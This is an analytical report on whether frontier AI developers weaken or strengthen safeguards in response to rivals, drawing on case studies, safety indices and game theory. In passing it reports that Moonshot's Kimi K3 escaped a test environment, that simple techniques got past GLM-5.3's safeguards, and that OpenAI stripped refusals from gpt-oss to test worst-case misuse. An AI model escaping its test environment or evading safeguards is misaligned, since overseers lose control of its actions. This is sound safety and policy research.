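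The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time but never worked against Anthropic's protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but researchers at the independent group Epoch AI also found GLM-5.3 dangerous. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that in controlled experiments the model produced working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, using about $1,000 of computing power.

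Some supporters of open models have begun to reconsider. In October 2026, after a wave of serious software flaws that some called "Black October", the researcher Nathan Lambert published a post titled *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He still saw the strain on security teams as a sign that defenders were responding as they should.

### What American developers changed

The fastest response to R1 concerned release schedules and prices. A week after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would "pull up some releases". On 31 January it launched o3-mini, its first reasoning model available to users without a subscription. But Altman had announced on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that o3-mini would ship in about two weeks, so R1 does not explain the date, although it may have influenced the decision to offer the model for free.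 Bringing a release forward is ordinary competition unless the company cuts its testing to do so, as press reports later alleged of OpenAI.

R1 also seems to have influenced OpenAI's decision to publish open weights. In a public Q&A on the day o3-mini launched, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing the strategy was not the company's highest priority. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019.

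Other American companies moved in different directions. Meta had been the leading American publisher of open weights but offered its Muse Spark model of April 2026 only through its own service, according to data from Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a major American lab returned to open weights that summer, while politicians in Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. The industry changes a lot in a year and a half, and each company had other reasons to open or close its models, so it would be rash to attribute all of these decisions to R1.

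There is little sign that American developers weakened their refusals because of R1. OpenAI did add its competitor clause in April 2025, less than three months after R1's release, but the clause doesn't refer to any particular rival and applies only to systems with High or Critical capability, which R1 probably lacked. If R1 prompted the clause, OpenAI was preparing for a later and more dangerous model. In September 2025, CAISI still found that Chinese models complied with jailbreak attempts far more often than American ones. If American companies had been copying DeepSeek's standard, that gap should have narrowed.

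### How OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its rivals

OpenAI gave up some safeguards when it published gpt-oss, because it cannot monitor, ban or correct anyone who runs the model privately. It justified the decision partly by comparing gpt-oss with models other companies had already released, and it published the comparison in unusual detail.

Earlier developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that an attacker would alter the model first, so they tried to build the most dangerous version they could. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, with 264 competition-style exercises. They did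 not release the altered versions.

For biology, OpenAI compared this altered model with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, and a version of its own o3 that did not refuse requests.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against open rivals | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | About the same as Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Slightly better than R1-0528 | Lower |
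| Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Clearly better than its rivals | Lower |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with browsing | About the same |

SecureBio's tests did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after the non-profit had finished its analysis.

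OpenAI compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with o3's, and every version of gpt-oss scored lower. On simulated networks, all the models scored zero unless the testers gave them hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve three quarters of the professional-level exercises.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even the altered model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology evaluations. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the model might add a small amount of new biological capability and posed "minimal marginal risk" compared with existing open models.

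OpenAI did not give the other open models the same harmful training it gave gpt-oss, so its comparison probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But the claim that another open model already scored about as well is based on gpt-oss as released, without a browser. The altered version was generally the most capable open model in the study.

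The clearest lead for gpt-oss was on the test that was hardest to prepare for. OpenAI had asked specialists to write down laboratory procedures they had used themselves but that were not available online, so no model could have memorised the answers. Both the released and the altered gpt-oss beat their open rivals on it. If that test is a better guide to practical help than the older ones, the release added more than the word "minimal" implies. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates are noisy and that most of their tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

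### A reset or a fair use of evidence?

OpenAI's use of the comparison seems mostly legitimate, because the case for release did not depend on it. The altered gpt-oss fell short of the High threshold in biology, which has a fixed baseline, so OpenAI could have cited that result even if DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had never published anything. The comparison would have been a reset if the altered model had reached the threshold and OpenAI had published it anyway, on the grounds that R1 was just as dangerous.

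On the commercial side, however, Altman's remark about being on the wrong side of history came eleven days after R1's release. OpenAI had by then kept the weights of its language models private for more than five years. If R1 led OpenAI to publish a model it would otherwise have kept on its own servers, then a rival's conduct did lead it to give up monitoring and the ability to withdraw the model. The loss was small because the model was below the threshold and OpenAI's stronger models stayed closed.

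OpenAI also raised the standard in one way, by testing an altered version of the model before release. A rival that copied the whole procedure would learn much more about its own model than by counting refusals.

The release still changed the baseline for other developers, who from August 2025 could compare their models with gpt-oss as well as with R1 and Kimi K2. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this and advised developers to consider absolute risk too, because a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical levels without any single large step. They also thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and that developers would probably need new methods to keep releasing models safely.

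### How long a closed model's safeguard keeps its value

Once an equally capable open model with weak refusals is available, a closed model's safeguards lose much of their value against people who can run the open one. How soon this happens depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, which researchers have measured in several ways.

According to Raschka, the best open model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability, slightly more than the three months it estimated earlier.

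The estimated lags are longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, identifies GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 found that American models tend to lead Chinese ones by roughly eight months, though this compares countries rather than open and closed models.

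*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figures are probably more accurate. The analysis also found that the gap had been smallest around the time of R1. Raschka adds that companies may have reached a given score earlier with models they had not released.

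If a closed developer launches a model in January with a filter that blocks help with hacking, these estimates suggest that an open model giving similar help without a working filter will arrive between April and November. The January filter then no longer matters much for an attacker who can run the open model. But by then the developer is probably selling a stronger model that has no downloadable equivalent yet. The lag can therefore justify looser safeguards on an old model, but safeguards on the newest one still block help that attackers can't get from open models.

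Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, though they could not stop similar abilities from spreading. Anthropic announced the model in the spring of 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because it could build sophisticated attacks on its own. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues describe as having similarly strong abilities, arrived within five months.

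Closed developers may also be able to lengthen the lag. The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If he is right, a company that controls access to its models more strictly also delays the open models trained on their outputs.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI gave up some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing the model's weights on 4 November 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* had announced the model on 23 October as a further-trained version of K3. Moonshot had noticed that the model became steadily better at attacking software as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed security-related data at two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks.

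Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test of how well a model can exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

By these figures, the cuts reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and the released model still solves four tasks in five. Wallace and colleagues found a similar result with gpt-oss. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data before training the model, which did not substantially affect its biology scores.

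The reduction is still significant, whatever the motive, because a developer of open models lowered a dangerous ability when a competitor's release gave it an excuse not to. DeepSeek already had an open model that scored 85.7%, so Moonshot could have stopped at that score and argued that its own model added little risk. It went almost five points lower and published the comparison. Moonshot also had reasons to be careful that were unrelated to its rivals' standards. K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment, and the White House had accused the company of using banned chips.

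Moonshot's justification, however, depends on a comparison with closed models, so it allows more dangerous open models as closed ones improve. Maier reports that the company does not want open-weight models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that it ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

The rule also compares models' abilities but not their safeguards. A closed model may be better at hacking than an open one and still help attackers less, because its developer blocks most of their requests and can ban their accounts. An open model that is three months behind and has no lasting safeguards could therefore add a great deal of risk while staying within Moonshot's rule.

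## Evidence that developers follow one another down and up

Moonshot AI had an excuse to leave Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability alone and did not use it, but one decision is weak evidence about a whole industry. Nine other changes, made or reported between 2024 and 2026, provide a broader test of whether developers follow one another. The three conditions for a baseline reset also apply when safeguards get stronger. Developer A strengthens a safeguard, developer B later strengthens a comparable one, and B would not have done so, or not so soon, without A's example.

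A case below counts as supported if developer B credits developer A for the change in its own documents. It is possible if the order of events fits but something else explains B's change about as well. It is unsupported if no rival is known to have moved first, or if B had already planned the change.

### Shorter safety testing at OpenAI

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now allowed days for safety tests that used to take months, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months in 2023, while some newer models were tested for less than a week. The word "reckless" in the headline of City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* comes from one current tester. The Financial Times story relied on eight people familiar with the matter, and Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back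 on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had also become less thorough.

When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new Preparedness Framework, published four days after the story. In it, OpenAI explains that reasoning models can gain new abilities with less training than before, so it releases models more often and needs tests that keep up, with occasional deeper checks. That is a good reason to automate tests, but it doesn't address the complaint that the tests had become less thorough.

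City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the competitors OpenAI was racing, but there is no public evidence that any of them had cut its own testing first. DeepSeek is a slightly better candidate, since it seems to have published nothing about R1's safety until after the release, but nothing connects its testing to OpenAI's schedule. The reports describe OpenAI cutting a safeguard under competitive pressure, but they don't support the claim that it was following a rival, and it may well have moved first.

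### Military use, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy on 10 January 2024, but kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or injure people. It said that it wanted clearer rules, and cited cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Meta's terms for its Llama models also prohibited military use, but on 4 November 2024 the company opened the models to American national security agencies and their contractors. On 4 February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms.

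Meta and Google both gave reasons to do with rival countries, and neither cited OpenAI's decision. Meta wanted American open models to succeed over Chinese ones, and Google's executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI. Reuters had also reported a few days before Meta's decision that researchers linked to China's military had adapted Llama for their own use, which gave Meta a more immediate reason.

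The order of events fits a change in norms. Google had made its pledge after a staff revolt over a Pentagon contract, and its executives presumably found the pledge easier to drop once two competitors had relaxed their own rules. But the American government was also becoming a keener customer over the same period, which could have led each of the three companies to change its rules independently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as gradually reversing earlier bans and joining xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work. This shows that the companies moved in the same direction, but not that any of them followed another, so the verdict is "possible".

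### The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use

The dispute of February 2026 is harder to judge, because one customer, the Pentagon, pressed several developers within a few weeks to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported on 19 February that one developer, which a source identified as xAI, had already agreed to this at every level of classification.

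According to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*, xAI reached an agreement covering classified systems on 23 February. The next day Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it relaxed its restrictions by that Friday. The designation would bar military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and lost the work. OpenAI made its own agreement at the end of the same week. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reported that OpenAI argued its terms were safer than Anthropic's. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of a further round of agreements announced in May, according to DW.

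As in the invented health ministry case, this would be a reset only if OpenAI had held out until it heard that a rival had agreed. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did. The company also disputes that it lowered a safeguard at all.

xAI's agreement could still have mattered, because it gave the Pentagon another supplier. A senior official had conceded to Axios that replacing Anthropic's Claude would be massively disruptive, and a threat to drop a supplier is more convincing once a substitute has signed. Axios also reports an official's admission that the quarrel helped to show the other three developers what to expect in their own talks. If that worked, the other developers were reacting to the punishment of a company that held firm, which may have frightened them more than xAI's example tempted them.

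Anthropic's conduct is evidence against any simple rule that developers weaken their safeguards when a rival does. It kept its two limits even though it knew that a competitor had accepted the terms and that it stood to lose the business. OpenAI's agreement is only a possible example of one developer following another, mainly because the Pentagon's pressure explains so much of it.

### Adult content and images of real people

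xAI entered the market for AI images in August 2024 with a generator that readily produced pictures of politicians and other real people. A newcomer with weaker protections can be the A in a reset. In March 2025 OpenAI relaxed its own rules and began to allow many images of adult public figures, who could ask to be excluded. It explained that blanket refusals had been too broad and that it wanted to concentrate on preventing real harm. It did not name xAI.

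These images can seriously harm individuals, but that is far from the mass harm that safety frameworks address. The first two conditions hold, but the only evidence for the third is the timing. OpenAI was launching a much better image generator that month, and users would have wanted to make pictures of famous people with it whatever xAI allowed. So this is only a possible case of OpenAI following xAI.

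Adult content is a weaker case, and the evidence does not support the claim that xAI reset the standard for OpenAI. In its first Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI said in May 2024 that it was exploring whether to allow such material in suitable settings. xAI introduced flirtatious AI companions more than a year later, in July 2025, and a "spicy" setting for images and video soon afterwards. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, on the principle of treating adults like adults. OpenAI missed that date, so by the end of 2025 it had announced a looser rule but not introduced it.

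### Promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and that some had made those promises depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the voluntary system eroding before governments have built a replacement.

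The best candidate in the record so far for one developer following another down is OpenAI's competitor clause. OpenAI added it in April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its own exception for careless rivals. OpenAI's document credits Anthropic's updated policy as the parallel for two of its new internal reports. That policy already contained the exception, so OpenAI very probably knew of it when writing the clause. But the document does not credit Anthropic for the clause itself, and the growing number of capable competitors could have led both companies to the same idea.

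Meta and Google DeepMind each issued a new version of its framework in April 2026, less than two months after Anthropic published version 3.0 of its own. They might have been following Anthropic, but the institute notes that several companies were updating their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, which would also explain the timing.

### Safeguards against biological misuse

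Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons, so it added filters against such requests and tighter security for the model's weights. On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having High capability in biology, with similar safeguards. xAI updated its framework on 20 August. According to the Future of Life Institute, the framework identifies five steps in making biological and chemical weapons for which xAI's models must not give detailed information or substantial help.

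Three developers had therefore strengthened the same sort of protection within three months. But on 15 April, five weeks before Anthropic acted, OpenAI had already committed in writing to strong safeguards for any model that reached its High threshold. It had also judged that its deep research system was "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats, according to a passage quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's models were getting close to the threshold, so it would probably have acted that summer even if Anthropic had done nothing.

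xAI is a more plausible follower. It acted last, after two larger competitors had made such protections normal for a leading model. But it had also signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice a few weeks before, so regulation may have influenced it more than Anthropic did. The spread of these safeguards is unsupported as a case of following for OpenAI and possible for xAI.

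### What OpenAI borrowed from Anthropic and Meta

The clearest evidence that developers follow one another is in two footnotes to OpenAI's 2025 framework. In one, OpenAI cites its adoption of Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports as an example of what it learned from other companies' frameworks, and notes that this parallels Anthropic's policy. Capability Reports record what a model can do, and Safeguards Reports record how well its protections work. Adopting them is a modest improvement, because staff have to assemble the evidence and write down their reasoning before the company decides whether to release a model. The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI followed Anthropic here, since OpenAI names Anthropic and its new practice closely resembles Anthropic's earlier one.

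The other footnote says that Meta's framework partly informed OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track. The resemblance is close.

| Meta's criteria | OpenAI's criteria |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Plausible |
| Catastrophic | Severe |
| Net-new | Net new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Instantaneous or irremediable |
| – | Measurable |

Here too OpenAI followed a rival, but it is doubtful that the change raised the standard. Criteria that a danger must meet also give a company reasons to leave dangers out, and OpenAI dropped persuasion in the same update partly because it did not meet them. Clearer criteria may help by focusing a company's effort on the worst dangers, but they do not add protection by themselves.

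### The nine cases compared

| Change | Dates | Reason given | Rival developer named? | Best other explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter testing at OpenAI | Reported April 2025 | More frequent releases | No | OpenAI moved first | Unsupported |
| Looser military rules at OpenAI, Meta and Google | January 2024 to February 2025 | National security | No | Government demand | Possible |
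| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | February 2026 | Its own terms are safe | Yes, as less safe | Pressure from one customer | Possible |
| OpenAI's rules on images of public figures | March 2025 | Refusals were too broad | No | A better image generator | Possible |
| OpenAI's plan for adult content | October 2025 | Treat adults like adults | No | A plan dating from 2024 | Unsupported |
| Weaker promises to pause | October 2024 to April 2026 | Pausing alone achieves too little | Only as a group | Legal deadlines, a shared problem | Possible |
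| Biological safeguards | May to August 2025 | More capable models | No | Similar test results, European rules | Unsupported for OpenAI, possible for xAI |
| OpenAI's two internal reports | April 2025 | Learning from other companies | Yes, Anthropic | A common need for records | Supported |
| OpenAI's criteria for tracking dangers | April 2025 | Learning from other companies | Yes, Meta | A common need for priorities | Supported, but not clearly upward |

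Both supported cases depend on a company admitting that it borrowed something. A developer has little to lose by crediting a competitor with a good idea, but it would be embarrassed to say that it had dropped a filter because a competitor had. Developers could therefore follow one another down as often as up and still leave much less evidence of the downward moves.

### Cheap and costly improvements

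The cases in which developers followed a rival upward suggest that they more readily copy measures that do little harm to their business. OpenAI could adopt Anthropic's reports and Meta's criteria without turning away a customer. Filters against biological misuse are a greater burden because they use computing power and sometimes block honest scientists, and companies adopted them mainly when their own tests gave them a reason to. A company that promises to pause can lose its position in the market. In December 2025, eight companies had policies that set conditions for halting development, and the Future of Life Institute criticises four of them for weakening their pledges.

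Eleven of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include security for model weights, even though it can be very expensive. This seems to be an exception, but a policy is only a promise, and promising security is easy. Security also protects the developer's own property, so a company has a commercial reason to pay for it.

Developers seem readiest to copy safeguards that leave their managers free to decide later, and this may matter more than how much money a safeguard costs. All twelve policies contain some form of accountability, yet companies have been slow to give outsiders a real check on their decisions, even though an audit costs little compared with training a frontier model. The Future of Life Institute complains that companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. This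 explanation is a hypothesis based on few cases, though the cost limit in Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards fits it.

### What the indices measure

Indices can show whether the whole industry is moving, which is hard to judge from individual cases. For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Eight of the companies also appear in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. Scores use the American grade scale, where 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D.

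| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |

Seven of the eight scores fell. The top three companies lost an average of 0.04 points and the other five lost an average of 0.24, so the gap between the two groups widened. It should have narrowed if the leaders were sinking towards the level of the most careless companies. The leaders' losses are also too small to mean much, since one reviewer marking a company one step lower would reduce its score by about 0.04.

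However, an overall score can hide the loss of a particular safeguard. Anthropic's grade for its safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- during the months when it withdrew its promise to pause, although the reviewers thought such retreats had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Presumably they gave it credit for other parts of the new policy. Anyone looking for a baseline reset therefore has to compare safeguards one at a time.

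The two editions are not strictly comparable either, because the institute added two indicators in July, one on military use, and reviewers choose their own weights. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objects that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own controls.

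A standard can also fall when newcomers adopt weaker policies than established developers. In the first edition of METR's comparison of frameworks, published in August 2024, every policy examined had capability thresholds. By December 2025 only nine of the twelve policies had them, because some of the companies that had since joined in wrote thinner documents. No established developer had removed its thresholds. A thin policy from a newcomer is still better than none, but a law or a board that takes "industry practice" as its guide would be following a lower average.

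Researchers can find out who changed what, and when, from the earlier versions of developers' policies in METR's *Published company policies*. The archive includes nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. No similar archive records how long developers test their models or how strictly they set their filters, so outsiders can follow changes in promises much more easily than changes in practice.

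### Car inspections and subprime mortgages

Researchers have measured the effect of competition on standards more precisely in industries with thousands of firms. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines 28 million vehicle-emissions tests carried out in New York State between 2007 and 2010 by 11,423 licensed facilities, most of them garages. The state fixed the price of a test, but garages could still compete for customers by passing cars that should have failed. Owners were 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car, and a garage that lost a customer also lost that customer's repair work.

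The researchers counted each garage's competitors within 0.2 miles. Each additional competitor raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after controlling for the car's age, mileage and model, the area and the year. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more competitor meant that about one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead.

Several comparisons suggest that competition caused the leniency. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other facilities were nearby. The effect was concentrated in cars built before 2001, whose test was easier to cheat. It disappeared for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to go elsewhere.

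Garages in their first year responded about four times as strongly to each competitor as established ones did. But new garages with no competitors nearby were almost a percentage point stricter than established ones, so by these estimates a new garage was the more lenient of the two only when it had at least five nearby competitors. This supports a narrower claim than Bennett and colleagues' conclusion that new entrants lead the "race to the bottom".

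The emissions study measures how many rivals a garage had, but not whether a rival had relaxed its standards first. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009), a study of American mortgages, comes closer to the definition of a reset. It uses more than 50 million loan applications from 2000 to 2006 to examine whether established lenders changed their standards when new lenders entered their city. It measures standards by the share of applications that lenders refused, and controls for house prices, incomes, unemployment, the number of applications and lasting differences between cities.

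In the subprime market, which serves riskier borrowers, established lenders refused fewer applicants where newcomers had a larger share of applications. When the newcomers' share was ten percentage points higher, the established lenders' refusal rate was 1.5 points lower, compared with an average of 51%. In the prime market, the same difference in share went with a refusal rate only 0.2 points lower. The newcomers refused 47% of subprime applicants, which made them laxer than the established lenders, but they were slightly stricter in the prime market. Standards fell more in the market where the newcomers were laxer, as one would expect if established lenders were following them.

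There are other possible causes. Newcomers could borrow more cheaply, and refusal rates were also lower in cities where lenders sold more of their loans to investors. The researchers warn against reading every estimate as a causal effect. The version Dell’Ariccia and colleagues published in 2012 emphasizes the demand for credit, so the result on newcomers, which comes from the earlier working paper, is best treated as suggestive.

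Some of this probably applies to AI. A virologist whose questions a model keeps refusing can switch to a competitor, much as a driver can try another garage. The pressure to weaken safeguards is likely to be strongest for those that many paying customers notice, such as checks that interrupt ordinary software work, and weakest for filters for biological weapons, which most customers never encounter. Like lenders who had sold their loans, AI developers would bear only a small part of the losses if their standards were too low.

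The size of these effects can't be assumed to be the same for AI developers. There are few frontier developers, and they can compete on price and ability as well as leniency. Journalists and researchers test their products constantly, whereas a garage's customers had good reason to keep quiet about a false pass. Some large companies will pay extra for a model that is hard to misuse, but no driver would pay extra for a stricter inspection. However, the garages that cheated were breaking the law and risked losing their licences, while an AI developer can often weaken a safeguard legally. Both studies also measured how standards fell under competition, but not whether rivals would follow a firm that tightened its standards again.

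## Whether one developer can restore a safeguard alone

A developer that regrets weakening a safeguard to match a rival can restore it right away. Getting the rival to do the same is harder. The developer can try in four ways, listed here from least to most binding.

1. It acts alone, tightening its safeguard whatever anyone else does. OpenAI did this when it paused some of its training in August 2026.
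2. It promises publicly to match others. Anthropic's Appendix A, with its promise to match careful competitors, is an example.
3. It makes an explicit agreement with its rivals, in which each accepts the same duty and they may settle how to check on one another.
4. It obeys a law that binds all of them and punishes whoever breaks it.

A developer acts alone, or "without coordination", only if its decision does not depend on what other developers decide. It may still hope that they will copy it.

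### Two games between two developers

Suppose developers A and B must each choose to be strict or loose about one safeguard, without knowing what the other will choose. Each developer's score measures how good the result is for it, counting its profits, reputation and share of any disaster. In each cell below, A's score comes first.

| Assurance game | B strict | B loose |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
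| A loose | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 4 by being strict and 3 by being loose. If B is loose, A gets 1 by being strict and 2 by being loose. Each firm therefore does best by matching the other, so whether both are strict or both are loose, a firm that changes alone ends up worse off. Both firms prefer the strict outcome, but they can still get stuck in the loose one.

A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to be strict. If that probability is *p*, being strict is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, to A on average, and being loose is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Being strict is therefore at least as good as being loose when *p* is 1/2 or more. At 60%, being strict is worth 2.8 and being loose is worth 2.6. At 40%, the values are 2.2 and 2.4.

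In the assurance game, A only has to change B's expectations. A public promise can help, since A will want to keep it if A believes B will be strict too. But B has a reason to doubt the promise, because even if A intends to stay loose, persuading B to be strict raises A's payoff from 2 to 3. A would be more convincing if it tightened its safeguard first and let B see what it had given up to do so.

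If a loose firm facing a strict one gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because it takes many of the strict firm's customers, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B strict | B loose |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A loose | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Firm A now does better with loose safeguards whatever B does, because it gets 5 instead of 4 if B is strict and 2 instead of 1 if B is loose. Both firms end up with 2, although both would rather have the 4 they would get if both were strict. No promise can fix this in a single round, because a firm that believed its rival's promise to be strict would still do better by being loose.

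Developers face this choice repeatedly, though, which can make it worthwhile to stay strict. Suppose each developer stays strict as long as the other has, and switches to loose safeguards for good after a breach. A firm that loosens first gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction *w* of the one before, the later losses are worth 2*w*/(1 − *w*) today. They equal or exceed the gain when *w* is at least 1/3. If *w* is 1/2, for example, the later losses are worth 2, twice the gain.

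An ordinary business would easily meet that condition. A developer might not if it expected the contest to end soon, with one company so far ahead that later rounds hardly mattered.

Repeated play can keep firms loose as well as strict, so if both are loose, one has to tighten first. If A does, it loses 1 in the first round. Suppose B announces before the next round whether it will follow, and A goes back to being loose if B refuses. If B agrees, A gains 2 in every round from then on. With *w* at 1/2, A should tighten first if it thinks there is at least an even chance that B will follow. With *w* at 0.9, a chance of one in 18 is enough. A patient developer can therefore benefit on average from tightening first even if it expects its rival to refuse, provided it can back out quickly.

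A penalty for being loose removes the need for patience or trust. If the penalty is more than 1, being strict is a firm's best choice in either game. With a penalty of 1.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, a loose firm gets 3.5 instead of 5 against a strict rival, less than the 4 it would get by being strict. Against a loose rival, it gets 0.5 instead of 2, less than the 1 it would get by being strict. The penalty could come from a law, a lawsuit or the loss of a large customer.

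### Which game fits which safeguard

A firm that is strict alone comes off worst in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. In its report on the employees' petition for a slowdown, Axios called the developers' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because a company that slows down alone risks defeat, but that risk fits either game. The games differ in what a developer would do if all its rivals were already careful. In a prisoner's dilemma it would still undercut them, so it needs repeated dealings or a penalty to stay careful. Reassurance may be enough in an assurance game, where the developer would gladly join them.

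Filters against biological weapons probably fit the assurance game, because a developer would win little business by dropping them, while an attack carried out with any company's model would harm the whole industry. Checks on hacking look more like a prisoner's dilemma, because the programmers they interrupt can switch to a rival's product. In both cases, a firm that tightens its safeguards alone gains little, since attackers can keep using a rival's looser product.

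A promise to pause could fit either game, depending on how much a developer expects to gain from a lead. A chief executive who thinks a few months' lead will decide who dominates the industry has a strong reason to keep going while others stop, and one who expects customers to still be comparing similar products in five years has much less.

Monitoring a model during training may fit neither game. Suppose monitoring adds 1.5 to a developer's score by preventing break-ins and lost work. Against a loose rival, a strict developer then scores 2.5 instead of 1, more than the 2 it would get by being loose. Against a strict rival, it scores 5.5 instead of 4, more than the 5 it would get by being loose in the prisoner's dilemma. The developer should then monitor its models even if it is certain that nobody else will.

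A developer's incentive to keep a safeguard can also change over time. While few customers use a model for security work, a strict filter loses the developer little business. If security firms later become a large part of the market, the same filter could drive many customers away.

### Hockey helmets

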